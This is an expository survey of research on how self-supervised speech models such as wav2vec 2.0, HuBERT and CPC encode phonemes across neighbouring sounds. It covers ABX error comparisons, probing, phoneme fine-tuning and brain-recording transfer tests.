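# Context dependence of phoneme representations in speech models

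## Phonemes, their neighbours and how speech models represent sound

In speech, a consonant or vowel takes different forms in different words. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) list four forms of English /t/ in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*. In *tap*, a puff of air follows the consonant ([tʰ]), and in *stop* there is no puff ([t]). In the American pronunciation of *butter*, the tongue only flicks against the roof of the mouth ([ɾ]), and in *kitten* many speakers close the vocal folds instead ([ʔ]).

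English speakers treat all four as the same consonant, because swapping one for another does not normally produce a different word. Linguists call such a category a phoneme, a class of sounds that distinguishes words in a language, as /t/ and /d/ distinguish *tip* from *dip*. A phone is a speech sound as pronounced. Slashes mark phonemes, and square brackets mark phones. The phones that can realise one phoneme are its allophones, and the choice among them usually depends on the phonetic context, meaning the sounds immediately before and after. Languages group phones into phonemes differently. In Central Thai, [t] and [tʰ] are separate phonemes, so a difference that most English speakers never notice can change a Thai word.

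Even where the allophone stays the same, its acoustics shift with its neighbours, because the movements for successive sounds overlap, which phoneticians call coarticulation. During the /n/ of *tenth*, the tongue is already at the teeth for the "th", and a vowel before /n/ or /m/ comes out partly through the nose. Sounds also affect the ones that follow them. *Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations* (2022) treats context-invariance as one of the critical properties of a phoneme transcription, meaning that the symbol for a phoneme stays the same even though its neighbours can have a massive influence on its pronunciation.

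A speech model is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, each a list of several hundred numbers representing a short slice of audio. Self-supervised speech models learn from recordings, without transcripts or a list of phonemes. Their vectors for /t/ differ between *tap* and *butter* and, less obviously, between *tap* and *top*. Researchers study these differences to find out whether such a model has learned anything like the abstract category /t/ or only a finely graded record of sounds and their contexts.

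### Triphones in earlier recognisers

Engineers dealt with the same variation long before neural networks took over speech recognition. *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (Young, 2001) describes the classical approach, in which a recogniser broke every word into about 45 basic phones and modelled each phone with a hidden Markov model. Each model was a chain of three states, each with its own probability distribution over acoustic measurements. Using one model per phone worked poorly because a phone's sound depends on its neighbours. *Mood* and *cool* have the same vowel in the dictionary, but the surrounding consonants make the two vowels sound very different, and the [p] in *stop that* loses its burst because of the consonant that begins the next word. Recognisers therefore used a separate model for every triphone, which is a phone together with its left and right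 neighbours.

With 45 phones there are 91,125 possible triphones (45 × 45 × 45), and most of them occur rarely or never in the training recordings. Engineers therefore let triphones share parameters. For each state of each phone, they built a decision tree of questions about the neighbouring phones, such as whether the left one is a nasal. All triphones that reached the same leaf used the same distribution. A large system had 5,000 to 10,000 shared states. The trees also provided models for triphones that never occurred in training. An engineer could look up exactly which contexts such a system distinguished, but self-supervised models have no such list.

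### From waveform to vectors

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) set out in *wav2vec 2.0* the design that the later models HuBERT and WavLM largely share. The raw waveform, 16,000 amplitude values per second, first passes through seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a short filter along the signal and computes each output from the few values under the filter. Because the filters advance several steps at a time, each layer shortens the sequence, and the seventh produces one vector of 512 numbers about every 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on just 25 milliseconds of audio, a slice called a frame. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* that the average phone lasts about 80 milliseconds, so a typical phone covers about four frames.

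At this stage a frame's vector depends only on those 25 milliseconds of audio. A neighbouring sound can affect the vector only through coarticulation, which changes the audio within the frame itself. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, call the convolutional output "local features". They found that the last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers correlate strongly with a mel spectrogram, a standard record of the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them.

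The transformer layers come next, 12 in the Base version of wav2vec 2.0 and 24 in the Large one. Each layer computes a new vector for every frame by taking a weighted sum over the vectors of all frames in the recording, with weights that depend on those vectors, and then transforming the result. The number of frames stays the same, so one second of speech gives about 49 frames, each with one vector per layer. Each vector has 768 numbers in Base and 1,024 in Large. A vector from the middle of the /t/ in *stop* can now contain information about the /s/ before it, the vowel after it or the whole word. Pasad and colleagues conclude that when a frame's vector contains more information about its phone in a later layer than in an earlier one, the gain comes from other frames, and that when it contains less, the information may have spread to other parts of the recording.

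*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) describes an earlier design, contrastive predictive coding (CPC). It has five convolutional layers, which produce a frame every 10 milliseconds, and a recurrent layer in place of the transformer. The recurrent layer processes the frames in order and updates a running summary, so its output depends only on present and past audio. If a CPC vector holds information about the next phone, that information comes from coarticulation in the audio already processed or from prediction.

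A transformer has access to the whole recording but may make little use of most of it. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured this use in two ways, one of which was to remove all audio outside a window around a frame and check how much the frame's vector changed. They estimated HuBERT's effective context at about two seconds on either side, in recordings that averaged 7.8 seconds. Most of what matters for phones is closer than that. With all the past audio but only 400 milliseconds of future audio, a phone classifier on HuBERT's vectors had an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 11.9% with the full recording. Robertson and Dunbar (2023) similarly remark that most of the information for choosing a character or word is within less than a second of its utterance.

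Their other method measures the influence of input frame $x_\tau$ on output vector $h_t$ by the size of the Jacobian $\partial h_t / \partial x_\tau$, which captures how much a tiny change at time $\tau$ alters the vector at time $t$. Adding up the influences at each time shift $\sigma$ from the centre, and scaling the total to 1, gives a curve $S(\sigma)$, so $1 - S(0)$ is the share of influence from outside the frame itself. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, this share grows from layer 1 to about layer 7 and then levels off, while the curve drops steeply on both sides of the centre. In an untrained transformer, the share also rises slowly with depth but the curve stays narrow, so most of the influence of neighbouring sounds results from training.

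### What the models learn to predict

Each model trains on a puzzle made from the audio itself.

- CPC predicts the convolutional vectors of the next 12 frames, 120 milliseconds of speech. It does not reconstruct the sound, and only has to score the true future vector above vectors from elsewhere in the data.
- In wav2vec 2.0 the training procedure hides about half of the frames from the transformer, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame the model has to pick the correct target, a discretised version of the convolutional vector, from a set that also contains 100 distractors from other hidden frames of the same recording.
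- HuBERT, by Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, also hides stretches of audio, but predicts a cluster label for each hidden frame. The labels come from k-means, an algorithm that sorts frames into groups of similar ones. The first round of training uses 100 groups of acoustic features, and the next uses 500 groups of vectors from the model's own sixth layer.
- WavLM, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, predicts the same kind of label from partly spoiled input. The training procedure mixes noise or a second speaker into some recordings, and the correct answer remains the label of the original speech.

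A hidden stretch of 299 milliseconds is long enough for three or four average phones. With no acoustics from inside the gap, a network must infer the hidden sounds from the surrounding speech, using traces of coarticulation at the edges and regularities in which sounds tend to follow which. A network that represents the neighbouring sounds well predicts the hidden ones better. Hsu and colleagues give this as their reason for computing HuBERT's loss on hidden frames only. They argue that with a loss on visible frames alone, the model would merely learn to imitate the clustering algorithm.

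The CPC experiments offer some evidence that how far ahead a model predicts affects how well its vectors represent phones. Van den Oord and colleagues trained versions that predicted different numbers of frames ahead, then trained a simple classifier to identify the phone from each version's vectors. With 2 frames, accuracy was 28.5%, barely better than the 27.6% for an untrained network. It rose to 57.6% with 4 frames and 64.6% with 12, then fell to 63.8% with 16. Audio 2 frames (20 milliseconds) ahead is so similar to the present audio that a network can predict it from the smoothness of the signal. At 12 frames (120 milliseconds), the target is often in another phone.

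Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for this gap-filling inside the trained networks. They ran the same English sentences through each model twice, once intact and once with stretches of about 205 milliseconds hidden, and compared the two sets of vectors for the hidden stretches. In HuBERT and WavLM, the two sets became more similar at every layer up to the last. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaked partway through the layers and then declined. The team tentatively suggests that the gap-filling task shapes all the layers in HuBERT and WavLM. Researchers normally hide none of the audio when they extract vectors for analysis, but the layers that learned to gather evidence from neighbouring frames still run.

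To fine-tune a model for speech recognition, engineers add an output layer on top of the transformer and continue training on transcribed speech, usually with the convolutional layers frozen. The targets for the English recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are mostly letters. English spelling uses *t* for the consonant in *tap*, *stop*, *butter* and *kitten*, so fine-tuning encourages the model to group these sounds, which the self-supervised task does not do explicitly.

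### Comparing the vectors of one phoneme

To compare tokens of a phoneme, a researcher needs to know where each one starts and ends. The boundaries usually come from forced alignment, in which software matches a known transcript to the audio, though a few corpora have boundaries set by hand. A phone covers several frames, and pooling reduces them to a single vector. Mean pooling averages all the frames of the phone. Pasad and colleagues averaged only the central third, to exclude the edges, where coarticulation is strongest. Centre pooling keeps just the middle frame, and Choi and colleagues (2025) prefer it because alignment errors affect that frame less. These precautions deal with overlap in the audio, but they cannot remove information that a transformer layer has brought in from elsewhere in the utterance, which may be present in the middle frame as much as in any other.

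Researchers can examine the pooled vectors with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the phoneme, from the vector while the speech model stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum, so it succeeds only if flat boundaries can separate the categories. The linear probe in the CPC experiment reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for a probe on MFCCs, a compressed form of the mel spectrogram, and 74.6% for a network of the same architecture trained end to end on phone labels. Adding a layer to the probe raised the CPC accuracy to 72.5%. The vectors therefore held phone information that the linear probe could not use, and the measured accuracy depends on the choice of probe.

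Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, argue that a high probe score shows only that the categories are accessible in the vectors. If a category correlates with another property of the training data, even a linear probe can exploit that property.

The alternative is to measure similarity between vectors directly, without training anything. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

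$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. The measure suits these models, since wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM all use it in training to score their predictions. In wav2vec 2.0 the loss for a hidden frame is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{q})/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{q}}}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{c},\tilde{\mathbf{q}})/\kappa)}$$

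where $\mathbf{c}$ is the transformer's output, $\mathbf{q}$ the correct target, the sum runs over the target and its distractors, and $\kappa$ is a constant of 0.1. The loss falls as the output turns towards its target and away from the rest. Raw cosine values still need care. Transformer vectors tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions, so two unrelated sounds may score high. In the gap-filling test, Choi and colleagues first rescaled the vectors to even out the directions. Other studies rely on comparisons between pairs, where only the ranking counts.

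### Three meanings of context dependence

If a model's vectors for /t/ in *tap* and *butter* lie far apart, the distance may reflect only the audio, because [tʰ] and [ɾ] are different sounds and any faithful description of the audio would separate them. To measure how much of the distance comes from the audio, researchers can repeat the measurement on an acoustic baseline, such as mel spectrograms or MFCCs, or on the model's own convolutional output.

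The baseline matters just as much when a phoneme's representation looks stable across contexts. A common test is to train a probe on a phoneme in one set of contexts and apply it in others. Partial success could mean that the vector contains a context-invariant code, a part that stays the same whatever the neighbours are, but Liu and colleagues argue that it could also arise because the phoneme sounds roughly similar in both sets of contexts. They therefore ran the test on spectrogram features as well as on CPC vectors.

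Context dependence can also mean that the model adds information about neighbouring sounds to a phoneme's vector. The [t] of *stop* and the [t] of *steep* may sound nearly alike in their middle frames, but a transformer layer can still give them different vectors because different vowels follow. Comparing matched and unmatched contexts helps to detect this effect. *MauBERT* (2025) does so with the ABX test, which checks whether a token lies closer to another token of its own category than to one of a different category. In the within-context condition all three tokens have the same neighbours, and in the any-context condition the neighbours may differ. If errors are higher in the any-context condition, the vectors vary with the neighbouring sounds. This does not show whether the variation comes from the audio or from the model, since different neighbours affect both. Separating the two requires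 testing the acoustic baseline in the same two conditions.

The remaining sense concerns categories. Listeners show perceptual compensation, hearing the same audio as a different sound depending on what surrounds it. Kirby and colleagues give the example of a fricative before a rounded vowel. Rounding the lips early makes an /s/ more like the "sh" sound /ʃ/, but listeners are more likely to hear /s/ before such a vowel, as though discounting the effect of the lips. To test a model for this, an experimenter places the same stretch of audio in different surroundings. Since the target's acoustics don't change, any change in its vector comes from the layers that mix information across time.

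A change in a sound's vector counts as compensation only if it moves the sound towards the other category, in the same direction as listeners' judgements. Kirby and colleagues therefore distinguish compensation from contextualisation, which is the mere presence of surrounding information in a vector. The two can have opposite effects on a measurement. Information about a following vowel separates tokens of /s/ according to that vowel, whereas compensation would bring an /s/ with lip rounding back towards the others.

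## Comparing phonemes in matched and unmatched contexts

The gap between within-context and any-context ABX errors measures how much a model's phoneme representations depend on context. In the ABX test, which comes from research on human perception, a listener hears two sounds, A and B, and decides which one a third sound, X, matches. For a speech model, a program instead checks whether the vector for X is closer to the vector for A or for B.

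### The ABX test

Take the phonemes /l/ and /r/. Let $A$ be the set of recorded tokens of /l/ and $B$ the set of tokens of /r/. Each comparison uses two different tokens of /l/, called $a$ and $x$, and one token of /r/, called $b$. The model scores one point if $a$ is closer to $x$ than $b$ is, nothing if $b$ is closer, and half a point for a tie. The average over all possible triples is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,(|A|-1)\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\sum_{\substack{x\in A\\ x\neq a}}\left(\mathbb{1}[d(a,x)<d(b,x)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[d(a,x)=d(b,x)]\right)$$

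where $d$ is the distance between two tokens, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of tokens, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The program then swaps the roles of /l/ and /r/, averages the two results, and does the same for every other pair of phonemes. Subtracting the overall average from 1 gives the ABX error. A perfect model has an error of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. The half point matters mostly for models that output discrete symbols, where many distances are exactly equal. A model that gave every sound the same symbol would tie every time and end up at 50%, as it should.

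Two tokens rarely have the same number of frames, so researchers align them with dynamic time warping. This procedure pairs the frames in order, letting one frame match several where the tokens differ in speed, and picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. The distance between the tokens is the average distance between paired frames. Researchers usually measure the distance between two frames as the angle between their vectors, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity.

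*fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) describes a software library that lets the user choose which properties the three tokens must share. Usually, all three must have the same neighbouring sounds, and they must either come from a single speaker (the within-speaker condition) or have one speaker for $a$ and $b$ and another for $x$ (the across-speaker condition). If the neighbouring sounds are allowed to differ, the same test measures context dependence.

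### From triphones to single phonemes

Earlier benchmarks for speech models could not measure context dependence because they compared whole triphones. *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "aba" and "apa", which differ only in the middle. Each token included the frames of both neighbouring phonemes, which were the same in $a$, $b$ and $x$. A model could therefore score well even if its vectors for /b/ changed completely from one context to the next.

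In *Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations*, Mark Hallap, Emmanuel Dupoux and Ewan Dunbar explain that the designers used triphones to avoid very short tokens and because they presumed that context-invariance would be too much to demand of the models.

Hallap, Dupoux and Dunbar compared only the frames of the phoneme itself, though the model still processed the full recording. They defined context as only the phonemes immediately before and after, and called the any-context condition "without-context". The best models had within-context errors below 2%, so short tokens were not a problem.

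The method needs frames much shorter than a phone. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examines Mimi, an audio codec that produces one token every 80 milliseconds, about the length of an average phone. Each token nearly always includes some of the neighbouring sounds, so an ABX score cannot isolate the phoneme from its context.

### How a neighbour can cause an error

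To illustrate an any-context error, suppose a model describes each consonant with four numbers. The first two code the phoneme, with (1, 0) for /l/ and (0, 1) for /r/. The other two code the preceding sound, with (1.2, 0) for /f/ and (0, 1.2) for /s/.

| Token | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| /l/ after /f/ | *fly* | (1, 0, 1.2, 0) |
| /r/ after /f/ | *fry* | (0, 1, 1.2, 0) |
| /l/ after /s/ | *sly* | (1, 0, 0, 1.2) |

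Each vector has a squared length of $1 + 1.2^2 = 2.44$. The /l/ of *fly* and the /r/ of *fry* agree only in the numbers for /f/, so their cosine similarity is $1.44/2.44 \approx 0.59$. The /l/ of *fly* and the /l/ of *sly* agree only in the numbers for /l/, which gives $1/2.44 \approx 0.41$. If $x$ is the /l/ of *fly*, $a$ the /l/ of *sly* and $b$ the /r/ of *fry*, then $x$ is closer to $b$ than to $a$, so the comparison fails.

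In the within-context condition, $a$ would also have to come between /f/ and the vowel of *fly*, as in *flight*. Its vector would be identical to that of $x$, so the model would never make an error. If /l/ and /r/ each follow /f/ half the time and /s/ the other half, the failing combination makes up a quarter of all any-context triples, so the same vectors have an error rate of 0% within context and 25% in any context.

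Yet a probe that uses only the first two numbers would identify the phoneme correctly every time. The failures come from the size of the other two numbers. With 0.9 in place of 1.2, the /l/ of *fly* would be closer to the /l/ of *sly* than to the /r/ of *fry*, and the any-context error would drop to zero. A high any-context error means that differences between neighbours often contribute more to the overall distance than differences between phonemes do, not that the phoneme information is missing or changes with context.

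Real models show similar disagreements between distances and probes. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Dutch, on English and on many languages. The researchers ran an ABX test on 59 Dutch phoneme contrasts, drawing the three tokens from different contexts and speakers. The Dutch model had a clear advantage with linear probes, but a much less clear one in the ABX test. The researchers suggest that information specific to Dutch occupies a small part of the vector space, which a probe can pick out but a distance over the whole vector cannot.

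In *SpidR*, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) compare two models that learn by predicting hidden frames, SpidR and DinoSR, and find that their ranking depends on the test. SpidR has a lower triphone ABX error than DinoSR (3.32% against 4.05%, same speaker, clean speech), but a linear probe that transcribes phonemes makes more errors on SpidR's vectors than on DinoSR's (4.86% against 3.21%).

### HuBERT, CPC and the spectrogram

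Hallap and his co-authors tested systems from the 2021 Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a competition in learning from untranscribed speech, and used a spectrogram as the acoustic baseline. The recordings were English audiobooks. With a single speaker and clean speech, they obtained these errors:

| Representation | Within context | Any context | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 1.56% | 7.26% | 5.70 | 4.7 |
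| CPC | 1.99% | 7.15% | 5.16 | 3.6 |
| Spectrogram | 12.41% | 21.13% | 8.72 | 1.7 |

By the ratio, HuBERT depends most on context and the spectrogram least. Hallap and colleagues emphasise this comparison and suggest that training makes the best models particularly good within a context. In percentage points, however, the spectrogram has the largest penalty of the three. HuBERT's ratio is high partly because its within-context error is so small that five or six extra errors per hundred comparisons multiply it almost fivefold. HuBERT also does better with unmatched neighbours (7.26%) than the spectrogram does with matched ones (12.41%). A large ratio is therefore weak evidence that training made the vectors more dependent on context than the audio already was.

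When $x$ comes from a different speaker, HuBERT's within-context error rises by 0.57 points, from 1.56% to 2.13%, which is a tenth of the context penalty. For the spectrogram, a change of speaker adds 6.68 points and a change of context adds 8.72. HuBERT's vectors have therefore lost most of the spectrogram's sensitivity to speakers but only about a third of its sensitivity to neighbouring sounds. The gap-filling task may partly explain this, since it rewards information about those sounds.

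Two other features of the test affect the size of the gap. The any-context condition mixes coarticulation with allophony, so it counts the [tʰ] of *tap* and the [ɾ] of *butter* as tokens that should be close together. Tokens with the same neighbours on both sides are more likely to come from the same word, which probably makes the within-context condition easier if the vectors carry information about the word.

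Hallap and colleagues also had to rule out a less interesting explanation. A model may place the information about a phoneme slightly earlier or later than the phoneme itself, so cutting at the phoneme's boundaries would include some frames that belong to a neighbour. This does little harm when the neighbours match, because all three tokens include frames from the same neighbouring phoneme, but it adds errors when they don't.

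To test for misalignment, the team replaced dynamic time warping with a weighted average that gives most weight to the middle of the phoneme. This method is more sensitive to misplaced information, so errors should rise sharply if misalignment is the cause. On correct phoneme labels with half of the boundaries deliberately shifted by two frames, the switch raised the any-context error from 2.95% to 4.46%. It had little effect on the real models. HuBERT's any-context error rose from 7.26% to 7.86%, and CPC's fell from 7.15% to 6.91%. Even with dynamic time warping, the shifted labels had a much smaller context penalty than the models, with error rising from 1.84% within context to 2.95% in any context. Misalignment can therefore account for only a small part of the gap.

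### Later models

The systems in that comparison date from 2021 and 2022. *MauBERT* (2025) reports newer scores on Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. The MauBERT model starts from the English HuBERT and continues training on 788 hours of speech in 55 other languages, with labels for phones or for articulatory features such as voicing. In the table, all three tokens come from the same speaker, and the scores are averages over the five languages.

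| Representation | Within context | Any context |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 13.23% | 18.05% |
| XEUS | 3.58% | 9.28% |
| mHuBERT-147 | 3.70% | 9.00% |
| HuBERT (English only) | 3.77% | 8.55% |
| MauBERT, phone labels | 2.96% | 5.49% |

XEUS is a self-supervised model trained on a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages, including these five. HuBERT was trained on 960 hours of English, yet its any-context error is lower. This suggests that training on far more data and more languages does not by itself make phoneme representations more stable across contexts.

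Unmatched neighbours add 4.82 points to the error of MFCCs, the acoustic baseline, and 5.70 to that of XEUS. XEUS therefore has the larger penalty on both measures, and the conclusion drawn from the English spectrogram does not hold here. MauBERT adds only 2.53 points. The team chose the best layer of each model on these same five languages, so all the scores are probably slightly better than they would be on new languages.

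Comparing scores from different papers requires some caution. Poli and colleagues found that the widely used Libri-Light code always left off the last frame of each token, which is a quarter of a four-frame phone. Hallap and colleagues adapted this code, so their scores may include the mistake. Its effect on the averages seems modest. For layer 11 of HuBERT, the average triphone error on English is 4.2% in a 2024 paper and 4.5% in *SpidR*, which used the corrected code.

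More recent benchmarks have mostly addressed other questions. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can discover the phonemes of an unfamiliar language, and its optional ABX test again uses triphones. On this benchmark, *GSLM2* (2026) reports ABX errors of 7.6% on the six development languages and 5.8% on the six test languages for a model called SpidR 2.0. Because the test compares phonemes with the same neighbours, these figures do not show how stable the model's phoneme representations are across contexts.

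In the easier version of the main DiscoPhon task, a system may use 256 discrete units, several for each phoneme, which the organisers describe as essentially allophonic variants. In the harder version, each phoneme gets exactly one unit. The best baseline without further training had a phone error rate of 64% on the test languages in the easier version and 120% in the harder one. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted phones count as errors.) Poli and colleagues attribute the increase to the strict assignment, which forces some units onto phonemes they represent poorly, so context is not the only cause.

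### Training with phoneme labels

Supervision with phoneme labels has reduced any-context errors more than any other method tested so far. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2024), in *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification*, fine-tuned HuBERT to classify the phoneme in every frame of 100 hours of English speech. A frame of /t/ has the same label whatever sounds surround it, so the training directly rewards context-invariance. Averaged over clean and harder recordings and over both speaker conditions, the any-context error fell from 9.04% to 1.87%. The within-context error fell from 2.98% to 0.87%, so the error after fine-tuning was still about twice as high when the neighbouring phonemes were unmatched. Fine-tuning on ten minutes of labelled speech reduced the any-context error to 2.4%.

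The MauBERT experiments show the same effect in new languages. With ten hours of labelled speech in the target language, the any-context error fell from 8.55% to 3.65% for the English HuBERT and from 5.49% to 2.88% for MauBERT. With ten hours of unlabelled speech, MauBERT's error was 4.82%.

Some methods lower the any-context error even though they don't target context. ContentVec and Spin are training methods that make vectors less sensitive to the speaker. Poli and colleagues measured errors of 6.89% for ContentVec and 7.63% for HuBERT with Spin, compared with 9.04% for HuBERT alone. The error was 8.26% for WavLM, which learns from noisy and overlapping speech, and 11.55% for wav2vec 2.0.

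The 2024 study also shows how HuBERT's vectors for one phoneme are arranged. The team sorted the frames into 500 clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The any-context error fell from 9.04% to 7.34%, perhaps because this removed some of the variation within each cluster. They then replaced the centres with bare cluster labels, which makes all clusters equally distant from each other. The any-context error rose to 30.00%, while the within-context error rose to 12.23%.

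Poli and colleagues infer that each phoneme has several clusters close to each other, for different contexts. Cluster labels don't record this closeness, so they make an /l/ in one context as different from an /l/ in another as it is from an /r/. The clusters resemble the shared triphone states of older recognisers, but they emerged without phoneme labels or a decision tree.

Removing context makes the vectors worse at reproducing speech. The team trained small language models on the discrete units and tested whether they gave real words a higher probability than invented ones. Accuracy rose from 64.3% with units from the original HuBERT to 73.4% with units from the last layer of the fine-tuned model. But when a synthesiser turned the units back into audio, a speech recogniser made more mistakes with the new units than with the original ones. On clean recordings, its word error rate rose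 from 3.8% to 5.8%. The audio also matched the original sound less closely.

### Limiting the audio available in pre-training

A different approach is to restrict how much surrounding audio the model can use. In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Robertson and Dunbar (2023) trained small CPC models in which a transformer layer had access only to a fixed number of past frames, from 2 to 128 (about 1.3 seconds). They trained five models for each window size and averaged the phoneme ABX error over 16 conditions, half within context and half in any context.

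The average error was lowest, at 14.2%, with a window of 4 frames, or about 40 milliseconds. It was 14.8% with 32 frames, 16.9% with 64 and 17.7% with 128. The only statistically significant differences were between windows of up to 32 frames and the two longest. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against windows of 640 milliseconds or more, but not that 40 milliseconds is better than 320.

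The ranking was similar when a speech recogniser took the vectors as fixed input. Without a language model, the word error rate on clean test speech was 25.1% with the best 4-frame model, compared with 33.2% for 64 frames and 30.7% for 128. Robertson and Dunbar suggest that distant audio adds little when a model predicts only the next 120 milliseconds, because the most recent audio predicts that stretch better.

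However, the gap between within-context and any-context errors was about the same at every window length, so shorter windows did not make phonemes more stable across contexts. A network limited to 40 milliseconds of past audio receives little information about neighbouring phonemes except through their overlap with the current one. Much of the gap in these models therefore probably comes from coarticulation and allophony in the audio, which a shorter window cannot remove.

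It is unclear how far the finding applies to larger models. These networks had about 2 million parameters, and even with the best window their error was higher than the standard small CPC model's average of 9.6%. HuBERT can use the entire recording, and Hallap and colleagues report errors for it that average 5.7% on the development recordings. A larger model trained on another task may make better use of distant audio, or learn to ignore it.

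### Context-invariance and word matching

A practical argument for context-invariance is that it should help a system recognise two recordings of the same word. To test this, Hallap and colleagues made representations more dependent on context by replacing each frame with the average of the 3, 5 or 7 frames around it, which blurs neighbouring sounds together. They then averaged the frames of each word into one vector and measured how well distances between these vectors separated pairs of the same word from pairs of different words. They scored this with mean average precision (MAP), where 100 is perfect separation.

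A blur of 7 frames raised HuBERT's any-context error across speakers from 8.04% to 15.34% and lowered its MAP from 48.25 to 42.90. The same number of frames raised CPC's error from 7.29% to 9.34% and lowered its MAP from 32.93 to 31.66. A HuBERT frame is twice as long as a CPC frame, so HuBERT's vectors were blurred more. The other systems followed the same pattern. Within each system, word matching generally got worse as the any-context error increased, and Hallap and colleagues conclude that context-invariance predicts how stably a model represents words.

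The blurring experiment mainly tests the effect of adjacent words. A word's vector is already an average over its frames, so blurring frames in the middle of the word hardly changes it, while blurring those at the edges brings in sound from the words before and after. The experiment shows that this contamination harms word matching, but context effects inside a word may do no harm. Every recording of *cat* has its vowel between /k/ and /t/, so even if those consonants strongly affect the vowel's vectors, they do so in much the same way each time.

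Comparing different systems weakens the claim further. Across speakers, CPC has a lower any-context error than HuBERT (7.29% against 8.04%), but it is far worse at matching words (32.93 against 48.25). Among the five systems in the blurring experiment, CPC and a close variant have the lowest any-context errors and the lowest MAP. Hallap and colleagues acknowledge that much of the variation between systems remains unexplained.

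Newer models allow a wider comparison because *SpidR* reports word-matching scores for the same layers whose any-context errors appear in the 2024 fine-tuning study. The word scores below are averages over clean and harder recordings. They use a slightly different version of MAP, so they are not comparable with the scores above.

| Model | Any-context error | Word matching (MAP) |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.55% | 38.4 |
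| HuBERT | 9.04% | 39.7 |
| WavLM | 8.26% | 64.8 |
| HuBERT with Spin | 7.63% | 65.1 |
| ContentVec | 6.89% | 58.0 |
| HuBERT fine-tuned on phonemes | 1.87% | 62.8 |

The two models with the highest any-context errors are also the worst at matching words, and fine-tuning HuBERT on phonemes greatly improved both scores. But WavLM matches words slightly better than the fine-tuned HuBERT, even though its any-context error is more than four times as high. A model can evidently represent words consistently while its representations of phonemes vary a good deal with the neighbouring sounds, perhaps because its frames also contain information about the whole word.

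## Decoding a phoneme at other moments and in other contexts

The ABX test compares whole vectors, so large differences between neighbouring sounds can hide a phoneme code that stays the same across contexts. A probe is better for finding such a code because it can learn to ignore everything irrelevant to its task. In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe to recognise phonemes in one context and then applies it in another without further training.

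### What transfer can show

With the made-up vectors for *fly*, *fry* and *sly*, a probe trained to separate /l/ from /r/ after /f/ would work just as well after /s/, because the same two numbers code the consonant in both contexts.

Suppose another model encodes /l/ and /r/ in one pair of numbers after /f/ and in a different pair after /s/. A probe trained in one context would identify the consonant perfectly there, but it could only guess in the other context, because the numbers it relies on would contain no information about the consonant.

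Liu and colleagues treat a probe's full transfer to all other contexts as strong evidence for a context-invariant code. If the probe fails completely elsewhere, they infer that the model encodes each phone as a unit with its neighbours. Partial transfer is harder to interpret because similar acoustics can also produce it, and they can even produce full transfer if the contexts hardly differ acoustically. A probe can also fail when the differences between phonemes remain intact, because a new context may shift all the vectors by the same amount and move them across the probe's boundaries.

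### The test in brain recordings

The transfer test came to speech models from neuroscience. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 participants with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity through sensors around the head. The participants listened to two hours of stories in synthetic voices, containing about 50,000 phonemes. The team removed the part of the signal that loudness and pitch could predict, then trained linear probes to read 14 phonetic features, such as voicing, from the 208 sensors at each moment before and after a phoneme's onset.

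The study trained probes on the first phonemes of words and tested them at other positions. The score peaked at 71% on other word-initial phonemes, 26% on second phonemes, 32% on third phonemes, 37% on second-to-last ones and 23% on last ones. These scores are percentages of the maximum variance the analysis could explain, not accuracies. MEG signals are very noisy, and accuracy was typically only 51–52%, compared with 50% for guessing. These small effects were still statistically reliable because the data included so many phonemes.

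Gwilliams and colleagues conclude that the brain has at least one code for phonetic features that doesn't depend on the phoneme's position in the word or on its neighbours. They argue that the results rule out a purely position-specific code and one that represents each phoneme only in combination with its neighbours. They leave open why the scores fell at other positions. The brain might also have a position-specific code, or the phonemes at different positions might differ in other ways.

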